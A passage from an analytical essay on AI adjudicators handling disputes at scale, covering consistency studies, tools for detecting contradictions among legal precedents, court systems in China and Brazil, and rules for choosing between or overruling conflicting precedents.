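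Other features of the study make the magistrates look less consistent than they were. When the researchers read 100 of the removed cases by hand, every one involved an error on a form, a record from another county, or a detail from the hearing that the database did not contain. Two cases with similar records could differ in how badly somebody was hurt, which would justify treating them differently. The AI experiments mostly used identical files, which is a much easier test. Opus 4.8's 89% agreement with its predecessor therefore does not show that AI models are more consistent than these magistrates.

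*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, although the task was marking exams, not deciding disputes. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models marked the same 15 essay answers using the same official marking rules. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the examiners scored 0.36 and a panel of three leading models scored 0.77. Most of the gap came from one question, and on the ten answers to the other two, the examiners and the models both scored 0.75.

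### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The Thai marking rules did not say how to mark an essay that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 marks out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and none consistently followed the strict one. The models were more consistent partly because nearly all of them filled the gap in the same way, and their high agreement score does not show that a qualified examiner thought they were wrong.

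*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model what a disputed legal term means assumes there is one correct answer. There may be two defensible answers, for example, to whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under an ordinance banning vehicles from a park. If human judges disagree, their disagreement alerts an appeal court or a legislature that the question needs settling, but there is no such warning if every AI adjudicator gives the same answer, even though the question is just as open.

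The Wolters Kluwer article proposes having several models, possibly dozens, decide each dispute together, because they cost so little. That should even out the quirks of individual models and make outcomes less sensitive to a single update. But voting cannot remove a tendency that most of the models share. A panel drawn from the 26 models in the Thai study would have produced the lenient mark almost every time. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, the models agreed with one another at least 70% of the time but with the actual courts only 46% to 54% of the time. The courts had split on those questions, so the models may have been right, but their agreement is poor evidence of that.

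Even correct and consistent decisions might not satisfy the people they affect. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that the consistency of AI models can itself make them less acceptable as judges, because it leaves too little room for the particulars of a case. They cite surveys in which 79% of lawyers use AI tools, but 96% of legal professionals think having AI represent clients in court goes too far. In another survey, only 9% of American judges thought courts should use AI models, and 68% were unsure. These figures show reluctance to give AI a central role in court, but they do not show that consistency is the cause, since people might object just as strongly to an erratic AI judge.

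Posner has a different reason for wanting people to decide the closest cases. In his lecture, he said he would want a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People could also argue about an AI's decision if the institution admitted the case was close. But a model that answers the same way every time gives the parties no sign that the case was close, and if its decision becomes a precedent, later adjudicators will have no sign of it either.

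## Can software find contradictions among millions of decisions?

An institution that cannot stop its adjudicators from disagreeing could try to catch the disagreements, ideally before the rulings bind anyone. Whether software can do this depends mostly on whether it has to compare sets of factors, which is easy, or the text of decisions, which is much harder.

### When every case is already a set of factors

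Suppose the institution has recorded a set of factors, a winner and a reason for every decision, as the reason model requires. The obvious way to test a new decision is to list every possible pair of opposing reasons and look for new conflicts. With m factors on one side and n on the other, there are 2^(m+n) pairs. The 26 factors in the CATO list give about 67 million pairs, which a computer could manage, but 60 factors would give more than a billion billion.

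Canavotto proves that two much shorter searches are enough. If a proposed ruling favors the buyer, the software first looks for an earlier case that the seller won, where the buyer's new reason was also present and the seller's winning reason is present again in the new case. If there is no such case, the ruling is allowed. If there is one, the software looks for an earlier case that the buyer won on the same reason or part of it, even though the seller had every factor it has now. If that case exists, the conflict was already in the case base and the new ruling adds nothing to it. Otherwise, the ruling would create a new contradiction.

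In the station dispute, the two searches confirm that a ruling for the buyer cannot rest only on the fact being public. The first finds Case 1, where the fact was public but the seller still won because they had asked directly. The second finds only Case 2, which does not help the buyer because the seller there had a weaker case than this one does.

If p earlier cases went to the other side and q went to the side that would now win, the two searches take at most p + 2q comparisons. For one million earlier cases split evenly, the maximum is 500,000 + 2 × 500,000 = 1.5 million. A computer can store 26 factors as a row of ones and zeros and compare two rows in a few operations, so the test would take a small fraction of a second. Testing a million new decisions a day against forty million precedents, also split evenly, would take about 60 trillion comparisons. Assuming one processor core does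 a billion comparisons a second, it would finish in about 17 hours.

Searching an entire case base for old contradictions takes p × q comparisons. For one million cases, that is 250 billion comparisons, which would take about four minutes at the same speed.

The formal check is therefore practical to run, but turning each file into factors is difficult, as with the two readings of the station file. Computing on the records cannot reveal a conflict that was lost in the coding, which is a good reason to have software compare the wording of the decisions as well.

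### Filtering 25 million pairs

Putta, Devasier and Li (2026), in *CaseFacts*, ran a search of this kind on US Supreme Court cases. They were building a test of legal fact-checking and needed examples of rules that the Court had later overruled. They had a language model write 10,471 short statements of law, without names or dates, from expert summaries of 3,299 cases. A second model, from a different developer, removed statements that the summaries did not support, then those that repeated or contradicted another statement from the same case. This left 7,583 statements.

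Checking every pair of statements would have taken more than 25 million comparisons, which the researchers considered infeasible even for a fairly small language model. They first tried a type of model that needs much less computing power and is trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, but it performed too poorly on legal statements for them to use its results.

They then filtered the pairs by similarity. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and statements with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists takes very little computing. The researchers sampled up to 1,000 pairs from each band of similarity and had the language model look for contradictions. Of the contradictions it found, 95% were in pairs with similarity scores between about 0.70 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the lists match exactly. Only 199,203 pairs fell in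 that range. The language model read them all and reported contradictions in 1,946, just under 1% of the pairs.

Finally, the model received the dates of each contradictory pair and judged whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. Its instructions were to prefer a reading on which both cases could stand. The finished dataset contains 500 statements marked as overruled. Human annotators checked 59 such statements and accepted 44 (about 75%), compared with roughly 90% for other kinds of statement.

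The filter made the search possible, but it may have excluded many contradictions. The 95% figure comes from samples of about the same size from each band, but the bands varied greatly in size. More than 99% of all pairs lay outside the chosen range. If just one in 10,000 of those pairs conflicted, the search would have missed about 2,500 contradictions, more than it found. Samples of 1,000 pairs could easily have contained none.

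Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some conflicts between dissimilar statements, but expect the number to be quite small. That is plausible for overrulings, since a court that overrules a case usually discusses the same question in similar terms, but less plausible for contradictions in how adjudicators rank reasons. One adjudicator might hold that a direct question outweighs public availability in a land sale, and another might hold the reverse in a dispute over ship insurance. The two decisions would share few words, so a similarity filter would probably never select them for comparison.

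Similarity search can also miss more obvious matches. The researchers gave search models an everyday statement of a legal rule and checked whether the case behind it appeared in the first five results. The best model found 54% of the relevant cases before training on their data and 79% after. An AI adjudicator that relied on such a search to find conflicting precedents would still miss about a fifth of them.

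### Five billion false alarms

One million decisions form about 500 billion pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a million conflicts, and that a detector catches 90% of conflicts but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It would find 450,000 of the 500,000 real conflicts and raise about 5 billion false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real. Checking them all, at one minute each, would take more than 10 million eight-hour workdays.

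Catching every conflict would barely change this, because it would add 50,000 real alarms to the 5 billion false ones. Comparing fewer pairs helps much more. The second row of the table assumes a filter like the one in CaseFacts, which keeps 0.8% of pairs and 95% of conflicts. The third assumes that the software compares each decision only with the 20 most similar ones, and that these comparisons include 80% of conflicts.

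| Pairs the detector reads | Number of pairs | Real conflicts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 500 billion | 450,000 | 5 billion |
| Most similar 0.8% | 4 billion | 427,500 | 40 million |
| 20 nearest to each decision | 20 million | 360,000 | 196,000 |

In the last row, nearly two-thirds of the alarms are real. Doubling the number of decisions would also only double the number of pairs to check, instead of quadrupling it. But the software would miss 140,000 conflicts, and the assumption that 80% of conflicts lie among the nearest 20 decisions could be far too optimistic.

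Putta and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. They ran their detector on 249,500 pairs of statements that were supposed to contain no contradictions, and it flagged 11,352, or about 4.5%. Yet in the actual search it flagged under 1% of pairs, so its false-alarm rate there cannot have been much higher than that. The most likely explanation for the difference is that some of the test pairs did contain contradictions, since 177 of the 500 statements used to make them were deliberately false and 43 came from overruled cases.

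A second detector could recheck the alarms. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, 5 billion false alarms would fall to 50 million. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller.

### Asking a model to check instead of decide

Filtering only brings two conflicting texts together. A model must then notice the conflict, and whether it does can depend on its instructions.

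Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, added contradictions to 91 short cases about US income tax, producing 108 altered versions. In one case, Alice and Bob file their taxes separately in 2017, and the altered version adds a sentence in which they file jointly that year. The models had to calculate the tax due, or return no answer if the facts did not determine it.

GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 were accurate on the original cases. On the contradictory versions, they gave roughly the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. For Alice, GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 both with and without the contradiction. When the researchers separately asked the same four models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported contradictions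 in 0% to 5.5% of the original cases.

The models handled missing facts differently from contradictions. When the researchers removed a number needed for the calculation, the models almost never gave the original answer. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number leaves a step the model cannot complete, whereas a contradiction gives it two values, and it probably picks one and continues. They did not record the models' reasoning, so this explanation is a guess.

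The researchers also tested withholding the answer whenever the separate check reported a contradiction. This raised the share of contradictory cases left unanswered to between 70% and 83% across all six models, including two that were poor at the tax calculations. It lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about 5 percentage points. Looking for disagreement among three attempts at the calculation caught only 11% to 35% of contradictions. Running a file several times may reveal a close case, but checking directly is a better way to find contradictions.

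The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over joint or separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those over dependants. Many of the conflicts over dependants were not strict contradictions. For example, a taxpayer can have a child but no dependants if the child fails the legal tests of age or support. Conflicts between precedents will often not be strict contradictions either, because a new fact may explain why two apparently opposite rulings are both right.

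This study is about conflicting facts in one short file, whereas precedents conflict across separate documents. Still, an AI adjudicator whose search returns two contradictory precedents is in a similar position, and it might follow one and write a confident decision that never mentions the other. As a precaution, a separate model call could check only whether the precedents conflict. This would take little compute, but it would need its own test.

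### Conflicts between documents

Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions within and between them. For example, one document required compliance reports by 30 March, while another set the deadline at 15 April. Human reviewers noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases, so careful reading by people is not a very strong baseline.

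The researchers compared three systems: GPT-4o, a cheaper model trained to recognise contradictions between sentences, and a combination of the two. When the two models disagreed, the combination used the more confident model's answer. It found about 34 of 38 contradictions within a document and raised four false alarms, according to counts calculated from the published percentages.

Between documents, GPT-4o alone found about 45 of 51 contradictions but raised 96 false alarms. The combination found 39 and raised 20 false alarms. One contradiction it missed was between requiring a vendor to return or destroy confidential papers when its contract ended and allowing the information to be disclosed then. The test pairs were difficult, since nearly all had been flagged by at least one detector, so the false-alarm rates would be lower on random pairs. The measured rates are probably a better guide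 to performance after a similarity filter has removed most of the easy pairs.

A larger benchmark, described in *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), gives an even less encouraging result. The researchers used AI to insert flaws into contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Some flaws made two parts of a contract inconsistent, and others put a clause in conflict with the law. The researchers then asked models whether each contract, original or altered, contained any discrepancy.

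On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered contracts, but the published scores imply that it also flagged around 95% of the originals. About half of the contracts it flagged had been altered, the same share as in the whole test, so its answers barely helped to tell altered contracts from originals. Some of the originals may have had real flaws, but probably not nearly all of them. When the flaw was a conflict with the law, no model correctly named the law more than 14% of the time.

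Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested only four models, all now old and most small, and they tested them on contracts instead of precedents. Newer models would very likely do better. But even for newer models, a high detection rate means little unless we also know how often the detector flags documents with nothing wrong. An institution could measure this by mixing pairs of decisions that lawyers have confirmed as consistent into the detector's daily work and counting how many it flags.

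### Finding the most coherent set

Checking pairs produces a list of conflicts. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) proposes a method that also shows how they fit together. A language model first extracts the main propositions from a text. It then picks out the pairs that bear on each other and scores how consistent each pair is. Because the scores vary between runs, Huntsman usually repeats this step 25 to 50 times and takes the median. The scores become weights from −1 (full contradiction) to +1 (full agreement).

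An optimiser, a program that searches for the best arrangement, then splits the propositions into two groups. The coherence of a split is

coherence = −(sum of the weights of all pairs that the split separates).

Separating two propositions that contradict each other raises the total, and separating two that agree lowers it. Suppose a model has scored three propositions about silent buyers:

- P: a buyer must answer a direct question about an important fact
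- Q: a buyer may stay silent about anything on the public record
- R: a seller's agent should search the public record itself

Suppose the weights are −1 for P and Q, +0.5 for Q and R, and −0.5 for P and R. Isolating P gives a coherence of 1.5, isolating Q gives 0.5, and isolating R or keeping all three together gives 0. The best split therefore puts P on one side and Q and R on the other.

The calculation does not determine which side to accept, because swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged. Huntsman breaks the tie by giving priority to well-established propositions, which in law could be a statute or a ruling from a higher court. If a senior tier has endorsed P, then Q and R need another look.

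Huntsman's most relevant example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. A model extracted 22 propositions from the oral argument. The best split grouped the main claims against segregation with three propositions from the lawyer defending it, including a concession that the "separate but equal" doctrine might not be valid. Huntsman concludes that the method mirrors the Court's reasoning. However, the case is famous and was almost certainly covered in the models' training data, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a new dispute.

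Scale is the main practical problem. A set of n propositions can be split in 2^(n−1) ways, which is about 2 million for 22 propositions and more than 10^29 for 100. Approximate methods can handle larger sets, but Huntsman doubts that scaling up alone would be very useful and prefers to break large problems into smaller, structured ones. For AI adjudicators, that might mean analysing a few dozen propositions about one issue at a time.

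The method also has two weaknesses that matter for precedent. It adds up weights, so a proposition repeated many times counts for more, even if the adjudicators repeating it are copies of one model making the same mistake. It also scores only pairs, so it can miss a conflict that appears only when three rulings combine. Suppose one ruling requires agents to follow their owners' lawful instructions, another holds that an instruction to stay silent about public facts is lawful, and a third requires agents to answer direct questions. Any two of these rulings are compatible, but an agent told to stay silent about public facts cannot comply with all three when someone asks about those facts.

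### Similar-case search in China and Brazil

Courts in China already use software to make decisions more consistent. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the Same Type Case Reference system, which China introduced in 2015. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software searches millions of earlier judgments for comparable cases. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft the judgment. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases of the same type, which gives those cases some of the force of precedent even though China is a civil-law country.

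China's Supreme People's Court introduced a language model called FaXin in 2024. According to Ferrari and colleagues, it alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from the AI's recommendation. The system logs every action with a timestamp and links it to the judge's performance review.

This avoids the problem of pairs, because the software compares each decision with one recommendation instead of with every other decision. A million decisions a day would need a million comparisons. If 5% of the decisions differed from the recommendation (an assumed rate), supervisors would receive 50,000 alerts a day. If each reader could review 60 decisions a day, the work would take more than 800 people, which is a large number but no longer an unreasonable one.

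But a departure from a recommendation may not be a contradiction. A judge can trigger an alert by correctly distinguishing an unusual case, and can repeat a common mistake without triggering one. If the adjudicator were a copy of the model that makes the recommendations, the two would rarely differ, so a lack of alerts would be almost no evidence that the decisions were coherent.

The link to performance reviews also makes the results hard to interpret. Fewer alerts could mean that judges became more consistent, or just that they stopped disagreeing with the software. Ferrari and colleagues accept that the system arguably reduces the quirks of individual judges, but warn that it entrenches conformity, particularly because today's AI-influenced decisions become training data for later models. The parties see the final judgment but not the data or algorithm behind it. The public database of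 judgments holds more than 160 million documents but is incomplete, so a search can miss conflicting cases that courts never published.

System 206, a related tool in Shanghai, helps criminal courts check evidence and is meant partly to reduce inconsistency between judges. Ferrari and colleagues report that studies found uneven benefits, with use concentrated in simple, high-volume cases. This concentration is less of a drawback for a system expected to handle mostly simple cases, but those cases are also the least likely to produce a hard contradiction.

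Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses software at an earlier stage. Its Athos system groups appeals that raise similar legal questions so that the court can settle each question once with a binding precedent. The software has to recognise when two appeals raise the same question, but not judge whether two rulings conflict. In 2020 and 2021, the court used Athos for 40% of the recurring legal questions it newly recognised.

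Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with helping to reduce the court's caseload. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the court, and the federal government's appeals to it had fallen by 11.2% from the same period a year earlier. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Athos, because much else changed during the pandemic. The figures also measure caseload, which can fall without the lower courts' decisions becoming any more consistent.

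## What should happen when precedents conflict or prove wrong?

Software can find a contradiction between rulings, but that does not settle which one the next adjudicator should follow. Suppose the seller won one earlier case because a direct question outweighed public availability, and the buyer won another because public availability outweighed a direct question. Under Canavotto's rule, either side could win a new dispute with only those two factors. Courts have several ways of choosing between such rulings, and these can give opposite answers.

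### Rank, date and overlooked cases

Di Florio and colleagues formalise the principle, widespread in common-law systems, of following the highest court and, among rulings of equal rank, the latest one. If a senior tier of adjudicators decided the first case and an ordinary adjudicator decided the second, the new seller wins. If the senior tier decided both, the later ruling prevails, because political, economic or social changes may have altered the court's approach.

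Before comparing rank and date, a court discards some precedents altogether. Overruled cases go, and so do some decided *per incuriam* (Latin for "through carelessness"), meaning in ignorance of a binding authority. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example based on the English courts. A High Court judge has six relevant precedents, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant:

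- Two come from county courts, one for each side, and bind nobody.
- An old Supreme Court ruling for the plaintiff no longer counts, because the Supreme Court later ruled for the defendant.
- A High Court ruling for the plaintiff went against that later Supreme Court ruling without any authority to do so, so the judge can disregard it.

That leaves the later Supreme Court ruling for the defendant and a lower court's ruling for the plaintiff. The defendant wins because the Supreme Court outranks the lower court, although most of the original six rulings favoured the plaintiff.

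Whether a case is still binding can depend on several others. If a court overlooks a binding authority when it overrules a precedent, the overruling fails and the old precedent becomes binding again. Software therefore has to trace whole chains of cases, and one overlooked decision found years later could change the status of many that followed.

When a court is bound by its own rulings, the rules can also lead it and a lower court to decide the same case differently. Suppose the Court of Appeal rules for a seller and later, having forgotten that case, rules for a buyer on the same facts. In the model, the Court of Appeal may disregard its own careless ruling, so it would decide for the next seller. A trial court may not disregard a higher court's ruling for carelessness, so it would follow the later ruling and decide for the buyer. Every seller who lost at trial would then have a good reason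 to appeal, and most probably would if an appeal took an afternoon and cost little.

### The latest ruling or the earliest?

Di Florio and colleagues write that US courts prefer the more recent decision, but at least two federal appeal courts follow the earliest one when their own panels conflict. The Eighth Circuit once let its three-judge panels choose between conflicting lines of cases. In *Mader v. United States* (2011), the full court required panels to follow the earliest opinion, because that opinion should have controlled the later panels that created the conflict. The Fifth Circuit applied the same rule in *USA v. Juan Delgado* (2016) because one panel may not overrule another.

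These practices are consistent if what matters is who had the power to change the law. A later ruling replaces an earlier one if the court that made it could overrule the earlier one, and otherwise it is a mistake. Most AI adjudicators, like those three-judge panels, would presumably lack that power, so following the earliest ruling seems the better default for them. Suppose 10,000 disputes a day raise the same point, and one adjudicator in 10,000 overlooks the precedent and decides the other way. The law would change about once a day if the latest ruling prevailed, but not at all if the earliest did.

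The disadvantage is that a poor first ruling stays in force until a higher tier acts, which could take a long time. Hellman, in the *Southern Illinois University Law Journal*, notes that the US Supreme Court was taking fewer than 80 cases a year, so a panel's decision might bind its circuit for as long as the issue mattered. Under another approach, cited in the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Hardesty*, a panel that finds an irreconcilable conflict must ask for a larger group of the court's judges to resolve it.

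In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a trial judge faced with conflicting rulings from the same court must follow the most recent one, with three narrow exceptions. The judge may depart from that ruling if later appeal decisions have undermined it, if the judge who made it overlooked a binding authority or statute, or if that judge had no time to consult the authorities fully because the trial was urgent. A judge may not depart from it merely because they disagree with it. The Court also told judges to stop asking whether a ruling was "plainly wrong", because that test is subjective.

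The dispute concerned a section of the Criminal Code that denied some people accused of violent crimes a defence of extreme intoxication. Ontario's Superior Court had issued four known decisions on whether the section was constitutional, and in three, including the latest, the judge had held that it was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said that the trial judge should nevertheless have followed the fourth, *Decaire*, which had upheld the section. The latest decision relied wholly on *Dunn*, and the judge in *Dunn* had not considered *Decaire*.

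Counting the decisions or following the latest one would have given the opposite result, which turned out to be right because the Supreme Court held the section unconstitutional in a companion case. This example shows that a rule can reliably pick one precedent without picking the best one, though it doesn't show that majorities are usually right.

Careless rulings might be far more common among AI adjudicators than among human judges. The Canadian court cites a view that such rulings are rare, but in the search tests on US Supreme Court cases, the best trained model missed about a fifth of the relevant cases. A ruling counts as careless under the Canadian test only if the missing authority would have changed the outcome. With human judges, whether it would have is a matter of argument, but an institution could give an AI adjudicator the same file with the missing case added and see whether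 its decision changed. It would need to run both versions several times to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

### Rank and time among identical copies

An appeal judge usually has more experience than a trial judge, more time for each case, and colleagues to argue with. Calling a copy of the model that decided the first case "senior" gives it none of these advantages. The UK Supreme Court sits with more judges than usual when it overrules itself, but a panel of 11 copies of the same model would mostly reduce random variation and leave any shared mistake in place. A senior tier would be more useful if it used a different company's model, heard from more of the affected parties, or included people. People could decide only a few questions a day, but each answer might settle thousands of disputes.

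Even if the senior copies decide no better than the rest, a senior tier still gives everyone the same answer, which is useful to an owner who mainly needs to know what the buying agent must disclose.

Rulings made close together cause a different problem. Di Florio and colleagues suggest treating cases decided on the same day, or even in the same week, as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's reasons. At a million decisions a day, a week's window would contain seven million decisions that did not bind one another. The Canadian court sets no window but similarly holds that a ruling does not bind a later court that had no practical way of knowing about it. Both approaches excuse an adjudicator who missed the other ruling, but later adjudicators still face two contradictory rulings.

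Di Florio and colleagues prove that rank and date always give a single answer if no two of the highest-ranking binding precedents are simultaneous. An institution could guarantee this by numbering every decision. But the law on silent buyers would then depend on the order in which the disputes happened to finish. A random draw would be no more arbitrary, and it would be harder to manipulate.

It seems better to treat such ties as open questions and send them to the senior tier. Courts usually have to wait for a party to appeal, which is one reason the Canadian intoxication question stayed unsettled for more than 20 years. Prosecutors had not appealed some of the rulings, and the Supreme Court held that they had no duty to. Software could refer a tie without waiting for either party. It could also help prepare the question. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool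 that does this for Italian criminal law. The tool generates the plausible decisions in a case, each with an explanation, for a judge to review. It also marks conclusions that rest on earlier judgments and not on the criminal code alone, because Italian judgments guide later courts but do not bind them.

### Counting precedents or weighing them

Another approach is to consider all the relevant precedents together and follow the majority. This prevents one stray ruling from changing the law, much like the civil-law practice of respecting a settled line of decisions. But a company could bring thousands of easy disputes to build up a majority in its favor.

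Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, tested counting against other methods on 201 US court decisions about whether police had enough suspicion of drug crime to keep a driver at the roadside. The courts found that they did in about 62% of cases. Human annotators had recorded 18 possible factors, such as nervous behaviour or a refusal to consent to a search, all favouring the prosecution. The decisions were inconsistent. Some courts found the contents of the vehicle enough on their own, while others found them insufficient even when combined with other factors.

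The researchers trained each method on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over 30 random splits. The strict method answered only when at least one precedent applied and all the applicable ones agreed. LOPA, the researchers' new method, weighted each precedent by its reliability. They compared both with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The scores are macro-F1, which weights both outcomes equally and equals 1 when every prediction is right.

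| Method | Cases answered | Score on answered cases | Score when unanswered cases get the majority outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority count | 83% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| LOPA | 86% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

LOPA answers whenever at least one precedent applies, so the difference between its coverage and the strict method's means that precedents conflicted in about 17% of the test cases. No precedent applied in the 14% that LOPA left unanswered.

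LOPA measures a precedent's reliability by how often courts in the training data reached the same result in cases where it applied. It converts that share into odds and multiplies the odds together. Suppose one precedent favours the buyer and has matched later decisions 95% of the time, which gives odds of 19 to 1. Three others favour the seller, but each has matched only 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Together, those three give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. The buyer is therefore ahead by 19 ÷ 3.4, or about 5.6 to 1, even though the seller would win a majority count. The seller would need eight such weak precedents to outweigh the buyer's strong one.

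This example assumes that both sides win equally often overall and that the precedents are independent. The full method corrects for uneven win rates and allows for uncertainty when a precedent has applied only a few times. It also drops a precedent when another on the same side makes it redundant, which avoids some double counting.

One of the traffic stops involved four factors, including the driver's nervousness, refusal of consent and suspicious answers. Two precedents supported the police and one, with exactly the same four factors, supported the driver, so a majority count would favour the police. LOPA dropped the weaker police precedent as redundant, gave more weight to the one supporting the driver, and correctly predicted that the driver would win.

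Over the whole test, though, LOPA beat the majority count by only 0.003 and the random forest by about 0.014. Each test set contained about 40 cases, so even the larger gap amounts to roughly half a case. Morello and colleagues describe the gain as modest and emphasise that LOPA can explain its decisions. LOPA relied on an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for an earlier probabilistic method.

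Predicting what courts did is also different from deciding what they should do. LOPA gives a precedent little weight if later courts often departed from it, whereas under stare decisis those later courts may have been wrong. The data had no dates, so the method could not detect whether a court had deliberately replaced an old rule. And if a million copies of one model followed the same bad precedent, that precedent's measured reliability would be close to 100%. Weighting therefore seems more suitable for choosing which disputes to send to the senior tier than for deciding which precedents bind. LOPA's predictions generally improved when it answered only the cases in which it was most confident.

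### When is a bad rule worth replacing?

A precedent can be consistent with every other case and still be bad. Suppose the rule that buyers may stay silent about public facts costs the parties an average of $2 per dispute compared with a better rule. Replacing it would cost $5 million in disrupted plans, because owners would have to rewrite their agents' instructions and some would have agreed prices based on the old rule. If C is the cost of disruption, n the number of disputes a year and h the harm per dispute, the change pays for itself after

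T = C ÷ (n × h) years.

With one million disputes a year, the saving is $2 million a year and the change pays for itself in 2.5 years. That would take 250 years with 10,000 disputes a year, and two and a half days with a million a day. High volume seems to favour quick overruling only because the calculation keeps the cost of disruption fixed.

More disputes probably mean more transactions, so there are more plans to disrupt. If disruption costs $5 for each dispute the system hears in a year, volume makes no difference. The table's last column assumes a fixed cost of $4 million plus $1 for each dispute heard in a year.

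| Disputes a year | Disruption fixed at $5 million | Disruption grows with volume | Part fixed, part growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 years | 2.5 years | 200.5 years |
| 1 million | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 365 million | 2.5 days | 2.5 years | 6 months |

Nobody has measured these costs for AI adjudicators. Updating an agent's instructions may be nearly free, which would make disruption much cheaper than it is for people, but renegotiating signed contracts would still be costly. The estimate of $2 per dispute may understate the harm, since a bad rule also affects sales that never lead to a complaint.

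The new rule also has to last. If the senior tier adopts it and changes back a year later, the parties save $2 million but pay for two disruptions, a net loss of $8 million at one million disputes a year. If there is instead a 50% chance of another change each year, the new rule would last two years on average, less than the 2.5 years it needs to break even. The yearly chance would have to be below 40% for the change to be worthwhile. Each overruling that people expect to be temporary therefore weakens the case for the next one.

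### Three ways to slow the changes

Prospective overruling applies a new rule only to events after its announcement. The Canadian court notes that rulings striking down a law normally apply retroactively, but courts sometimes make them purely prospective or suspend their effect. Prospective overruling by AI adjudicators would protect a buyer whose agent stayed silent when the law allowed it.

If disputes arise six months after a sale on average, about 500,000 sellers would still have their cases decided under a rule that the senior tier had already rejected, costing them $2 each, or $1 million in total. The seller who persuaded the tier to change the rule would also lose, so sellers would have little reason to argue for a change. The tier could make an exception for that seller, but it would then be treating that seller better than others in the same position.

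Prospective effect also doesn't limit the number of changes, and might even increase it. Suppose leaving past sales under the old rule cut the cost of disruption from $5 million to $2 million. A change would then pay for itself in 18 months instead of 2.5 years, even with the six-month delay before the new rule reached the average dispute. If the rule changed every month and disputes could arise up to two years after a sale, adjudicators would have to apply about two dozen versions at once.

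Allowing precedent to change only on fixed dates limits how often it changes. With one date a year, an owner would need to update the buying agent for these changes at most once a year. The senior tier could also check the planned changes against one another before they took effect, as part of a periodic consolidation or separately.

On average, though, a justified change would wait six months. At one million disputes a year, that again means 500,000 decisions under the bad rule, at a cost of $1 million. At one million a day, the delay would cost about $365 million, far more than the $5 million disruption. Monthly dates would reduce this to about $30 million but would allow 12 changes a year. The institution could instead keep the annual date and hold the affected disputes until then, so that nobody lost under the rejected rule, but some sellers would wait almost a year for a decision.

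The most familiar limit is a higher standard for overruling. In the Eleventh Circuit, a new Supreme Court decision allows a panel to depart from an earlier panel's decision only if it is "clearly on point". *Conflicts of Precedent* reports that in some other circuits, a panel can overrule circuit precedent when a Supreme Court decision merely casts doubt on it.

High volume makes a strict standard for overruling more important, because a good rule faces many more challenges. Suppose each challenge to a good rule has a 1% chance of succeeding by mistake. A court that hears one challenge every ten years would wrongly overrule a good rule about once in a thousand years. A senior tier that hears 1,000 a year would do so about ten times a year. Reducing that to once a century would require lowering the chance per challenge to one in 100,000. Asking the model to be very confident probably wouldn't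 achieve that, since its confidence is no more objective than a judge's belief that a precedent is plainly wrong. Requiring a new statute or measured harm across many disputes would be a better safeguard.

But a stricter standard also defeats some challenges that deserve to succeed. If the stricter standard kept the bad rule in force for three more years, sellers and buyers would lose $6 million at one million disputes a year, which is more than the disruption it was meant to prevent would cost. Another option is to hear all the challenges to a rule together once a year. A good rule would then face one chance of being mistakenly overruled each year instead of 1,000, without a stricter standard. The parties waiting for that hearing would still bear the cost of the delay.

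## Should every decision become a precedent?

Contradictions and repeated overrulings are easier to manage when fewer decisions are binding. Busy courts and agencies have long relied on this, deciding every case they have to but letting only some decisions constrain later ones.

### One appeal in seven

The US federal courts of appeals must decide every appeal against a trial court's final decision (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*), whereas the Supreme Court mostly chooses its cases. The appeal courts therefore can't limit how many cases they decide, but they can choose how many of their decisions become precedent. Later panels don't have to follow the rest, which are called "unpublished" even though anyone can now read them online.

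The judges who decide an appeal usually also choose whether to publish their opinion, using criteria in their court's rules. The Ninth Circuit's criteria include whether the opinion establishes or changes a rule of law, or draws attention to one that people seem to have overlooked.

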